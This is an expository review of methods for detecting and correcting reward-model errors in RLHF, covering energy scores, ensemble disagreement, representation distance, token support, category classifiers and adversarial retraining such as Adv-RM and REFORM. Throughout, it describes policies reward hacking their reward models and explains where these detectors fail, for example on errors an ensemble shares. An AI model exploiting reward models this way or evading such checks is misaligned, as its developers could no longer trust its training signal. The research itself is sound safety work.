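LeVine and colleagues published an early baseline in November 2023. They tested an openly available reward model from OpenAssistant on pairs of English summaries similar to its training data. Each prompt is a text to summarise, and the two responses are summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives percentages averaged over the three languages.

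| Translated | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompts | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| Responses | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. The translation program may have caused some of the larger drop by blurring the differences between two summaries.

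To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. Mild corruption of the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident there. With heavy corruption, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on clean text. This doesn't make the model useful on such text, since a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. The original labels may not even apply to heavily corrupted summaries. The translated responses gave results similar to a corruption probability of about 15%, which is in the overconfident range, so a reward model's own confidence is a poor way to detect a moderate shift.

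### The energy score and its free constant

LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector from image classification called the energy score. For a pair of responses it is

S = −log(e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))).

The score is based on the idea that a network gives high outputs to inputs like those in its training data. A high S means low rewards, which suggests an unfamiliar pair. The score takes almost no compute and requires no access to the reward model's internals. In the results below, AUROC measures how well the score separates unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones, and guessing gives 50%.

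| Translated | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1 | 71.5 |
| Responses | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| Both | 77.1 | 60.2 |

The meaning of the last column depends on which inputs count as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) counts familiar inputs as positive, so the threshold lets 95% of them through, and the false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also get through. LeVine and colleagues do not state their convention, but the detector is not good enough for routine use under either one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have translated responses. If familiar pairs count as positive, the detector flags 45 of the 900 familiar pairs and only about 29 of the 100 translated ones. If unfamiliar pairs count as positive, it catches 95 of the translated pairs but also flags about 640 of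 the familiar ones.

The energy score also has a basic flaw. If c is added to both rewards for a prompt, then

−log(e^(r(x, y₁) + c) + e^(r(x, y₂) + c)) = S − c.

The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when the same constant is added to both rewards in a pair, so training does not fix the energy score. Suppose an English pair has rewards of 2 and 1, and a translated pair has 0.5 and −0.5. Their energy scores are −2.31 and −0.81. Lower scores indicate more familiar inputs, so the translated pair correctly looks less familiar. Another reward model might give the translated pair 3.5 and 2.5. Its loss, accuracy and calibration would be the same, but the translated pair's energy score would be −3.81, making it look more familiar than the English pair.

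The score was somewhat informative in these experiments, as raw rewards were in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's. But a developer has to set the threshold separately for each reward model and test it on examples of the relevant shift. The detector is especially unsuited to reinforcement learning because the policy learns to write responses with high rewards, so responses that exploit the reward model have low energy scores and look familiar.

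### Disagreement among reward models

Later detectors use more information than one model's scores. Four of them differ in what they look for and what they cost:

| Detector | Warning sign | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models give different scores | Training and running each additional model |
| Distance in a compressed representation | The response is far from the policy's earlier responses | Training a reward model of a special kind |
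| Token support | The response contains a token that does not fit the preference data | Almost none, as one network gives both outputs |
| Category classifier | The input resembles a category where the reward model is weak | Generating examples and training one added layer |

Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds should agree where the data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores for one response, after scaling each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

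One study compared the disagreement between two reward models with the scores of the gold model that had labelled their training data. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models, it was −0.70. Large disagreement therefore seems to be a useful warning, but small differences are mostly noise. The −0.70 correlation partly results from the set-up, because the exploiting policy earned more reward when the other model's score was low, and that model is a reasonable judge of quality.

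Models that share a shortcut can agree and all be wrong. Suppose three reward models learned from a pool in which longer responses usually won, and each overrates long responses by 3 points. They score a short, correct response and a long, wrong one:

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 3 | 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| Long, wrong | 1 | 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

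The wrong response's mean score is 1 point higher than the correct one's, and its scores vary less across the models. Subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty therefore widens the wrong response's lead to 1.33 points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general rule. Let each model's error be the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. With J models,

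variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average squared disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

If the models' shared and independent errors each have variance 1, the mean error of four models has variance 1.25 and their disagreement is 0.75. With 100 models, the variance of the mean error falls only to 1.01. If the shared error has variance 4 instead, the mean error of four models has variance 4.25, but their disagreement is still 0.75.

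No method that uses only an ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its models share. Afrin and Shihab point out that the scores stay the same if some amount h is added to a response's true quality and subtracted from every model's error, so a good response can get the same scores as one that every model overrates by the same amount. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as human ratings or an answer key. A single stronger judge is an imperfect substitute, because its own random mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble.

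The free constant is a problem here too. If one model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and −1, both score the first response 1 point higher, but their scores for each response differ by 2 points. Comparing the score gaps between responses to the same prompt removes offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, which scaling each model's scores over the whole dataset does not.

Averaging several models can still help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly an ensemble's average improves as separately trained models are added. But models trained separately on the same data can all learn the same shortcut. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators first improved on GSM8K, then got worse while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same collapse had happened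 with a single evaluator.

### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses with a single reward model, InfoRM. It first compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers with some random noise, then computes the reward from that list. Its loss on a pair is the Bradley–Terry loss plus

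β × (KL_w + KL_l),

where each KL term measures how far the distribution of the list for that response is from a standard normal distribution. Keeping any detail about a response raises the KL term, so training tends to keep only details that help to predict preferences.

The detector compares a new response's list s with those of responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

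D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures distance in units of the usual variation in each direction. Suppose the list has two independent entries with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response that is 2 units from the mean in only the first entry has a distance of 1, while one that is 2 units from the mean in only the second has a distance of 4. If the earlier responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a distance above about 3, so a detector with that threshold flags the second response. The share of a policy's responses that it flags is a running measure of how far the policy has drifted.

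Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in reinforcement learning and later rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had much larger distances than the others. But GPT-4 worked from a list of known faults, including excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so the test gives little evidence about faults that nobody has described yet.

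The detector also measures how much the policy has changed, which is different from how unfamiliar its answers are to the reward model. If the policy padded its answers from the start, the detector does not treat padding as unusual, even if the reward model overrates it. A policy that learns a new and better way to answer could trigger a warning.

This signal depends on InfoRM's compression. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation, and even in InfoRM, Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate exploitative responses from others. This may help explain why distance and ensemble disagreement gave opposite indications of risk in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which used cosine distance in an ordinary reward model. As a DPO setting that holds the policy near its starting point got stronger, the policy's responses moved closer to the reward model's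 training data, but disagreement within the ensemble rose.

### Tokens that the preference data support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares responses with the reward model's training data more directly. The reward model keeps the language model's original output layer alongside a new one for the reward. While the new layer learns preferences, the original one learns to predict the next token in the preference dataset's responses. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens has a predicted probability of zero. Since a language model never outputs a probability of exactly zero, a working version needs a small cutoff.

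Dai and colleagues collected responses throughout reinforcement learning and paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. This is some of the best evidence that a detector finds wrong scores, not just unusual text. However, unsupported responses were more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to exploit the reward model's errors, so unfamiliar tokens may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

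The rule can miss a false answer made entirely of supported tokens, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". It is also more likely to flag long responses, because each token is another chance to fall below the cutoff. If each token of a normal response has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the detector flags 10% of 100-token responses and 63% of 1,000-token responses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the preference data may not support any response to an unfamiliar prompt.

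### A second output for weak categories

A developer who knows which kinds of input a reward model handles badly can train a classifier to recognise them. Abbas and colleagues did this for Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a reward model that got 98% of RewardBench's chat pairs right but only 58% of its reasoning pairs. They froze the model, so its rewards stayed the same, and added one layer that labels an input as chat or reasoning.

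Llama 3 70B wrote the examples of reasoning, so the classifier could be trained without real ones. It was right on 94.8% of test inputs, compared with 95.2% for a version trained on real examples. However, chat is easy to tell from mathematics and code. In another experiment, where the familiar data were about one kind of harmful content, the same approach was much less reliable at telling similar categories apart. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, it accepted none of the school mathematics problems, but it accepted 56% and 66% of inputs in two tests with other kinds of harm. A version trained on real examples still accepted 22% and 51%.

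The classifier can only detect weaknesses that someone has already measured and named, so it would label a new kind of exploit within chat as chat and fail to flag it.

### Unusual inputs and wrong scores

A detector can identify unusual inputs perfectly and still be poor at finding a reward model's errors. In LeVine and colleagues' results, the reward model gets 27.7% of ordinary pairs wrong and 34.3% of pairs with translated responses. Given 1,000 pairs of each kind, a detector that flags only the translated pairs, and all of them, would find 343 of the 620 errors (55%), but about two thirds of its flags would be on pairs that the model ranked correctly. When the prompts are translated instead, the error rate is 29.7% among flagged pairs and 27.7% among the rest, so even a perfect language detector is almost useless for finding errors.

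An experiment by Bukharin and colleagues supports the same point about disagreement. They trained a policy to find responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second one scores low. In the main version, they gave the second model's score several times the weight of the first's. By a strict standard, 93% of the resulting responses were overrated by the target and very bad according to the gold model. When the two scores had equal weight, so that the policy maximised the difference between them, only 16% met this standard, because most of the responses that the models disagreed about were not bad enough to meet it.

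The more useful test is whether the reward model makes fewer errors on the inputs that a detector accepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested several detectors this way on three preference datasets, measuring accuracy on the half of responses with the lowest uncertainty. The detectors included ensembles and dropout, which scores a response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. Most did better than choosing responses at random, but their results varied between datasets. The paper's own method, which predicts a range for each reward, did best. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a common framework for such comparisons that tests both the accuracy of a reward model's preferences and the calibration of its uncertainty.

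### Abstaining, penalising and asking for labels

The simplest response to a flagged input is to abstain. Abbas and colleagues suggest discarding the reward for inputs in weak categories. In best-of-N sampling, a program could return an ordinary answer instead of the highest-scoring one, or send the candidates to a person. Abstaining also discards correct scores. At 58% accuracy on reasoning, more than half of the discarded comparisons would have been right, and a policy cannot learn from reasoning problems if it receives no reward for them.

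Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward. For an ensemble, the penalty can be a multiple of the standard deviation, subtracted from the mean score. Bukharin and colleagues expect this to add noise to most of training, since disagreement was unrelated to quality on ordinary responses. Miao and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. In their comparisons using Llama 2, GPT-4 judged the policy trained with this penalty better than one trained with InfoRM alone in 39% of harmlessness comparisons and worse in 16%. For helpfulness, the figures were 28% and 24%. The penalty seems to help mainly where exploitation is common.

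Dai and colleagues apply the penalty to single tokens. Their method trains PPO's value network to give the lowest possible value to every token unsupported by the preference data. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it stays within that data. In experiments with reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising with this method but eventually fell with most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four models. The method also rules out good responses that contain something absent from the preference data.

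Fresh human labels provide information that a reward model's scores cannot. Developers could use a detector to choose which responses people label, but Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. An advantage of random choice is that it sometimes includes responses that every model in the ensemble overrates. Developers should probably spend part of their labelling budget on responses that no detector has flagged.

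### Generating new training pairs

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors and train on them. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses the exploiting policy to find these errors. It keeps responses that have a high reward from the target model and unusually large disagreement. It then pairs each with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labels the ordinary response as better. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

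The attacks exposed crude errors in leading reward models of the time. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, one with 70 billion failed to detect gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one with 340 billion rewarded missing punctuation. Human judges checked samples of about 50 attacks per model and confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of them, respectively.

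Policies trained with the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the experiments with a gold model, their best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality no longer fell later in training. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, versus 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. Because the search relies on a second reward model, it misses responses that both models overrate.

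*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that needs no second reward model. REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found especially influential. For each pair, it looks for a good response that gets a low reward and a bad response that gets a high one.

To write the good response, a policy that follows the annotators' preferences proposes its most likely next tokens. The program picks the token with the lowest value of

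r(x, response so far) − α log π(token),

where π is the policy's probability for the token and α sets how much fluency matters. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.) With α = 0.1, a token that gives a reward of 1.0 and has a probability of 50% has a value of 1.07. One that gives 0.8 but has a probability of 5% has a value of 1.10, so the program keeps the likelier token despite its higher reward. For the bad response, a policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the program looks for high rewards instead.

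REFORM adds a generated response to the training data only if the reward model scores it wrongly, for example by scoring the new good response below the pair's original bad one. It gives the new pair the correct label and retrains the reward model on all the data. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested how much accuracy fell when a language model made responses wordier or repeated, misspelled or capitalized harmful words. In the version published in 2026, they report that REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

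The accuracy of REFORM's labels depends on whether its two policies write the intended kinds of response. If the supposedly good policy writes a bad answer and the reward model rightly scores it low, the method adds a wrong label to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to measure how often the responses were of the intended kind, and they suggest human labelling as a further check. They also allow developers to steer an existing language model with the reward model instead of training the two policies separately. This saves work, but the responses treated as good then depend partly on the reward model's own scores, so errors in those scores can pass into the corrected labels.
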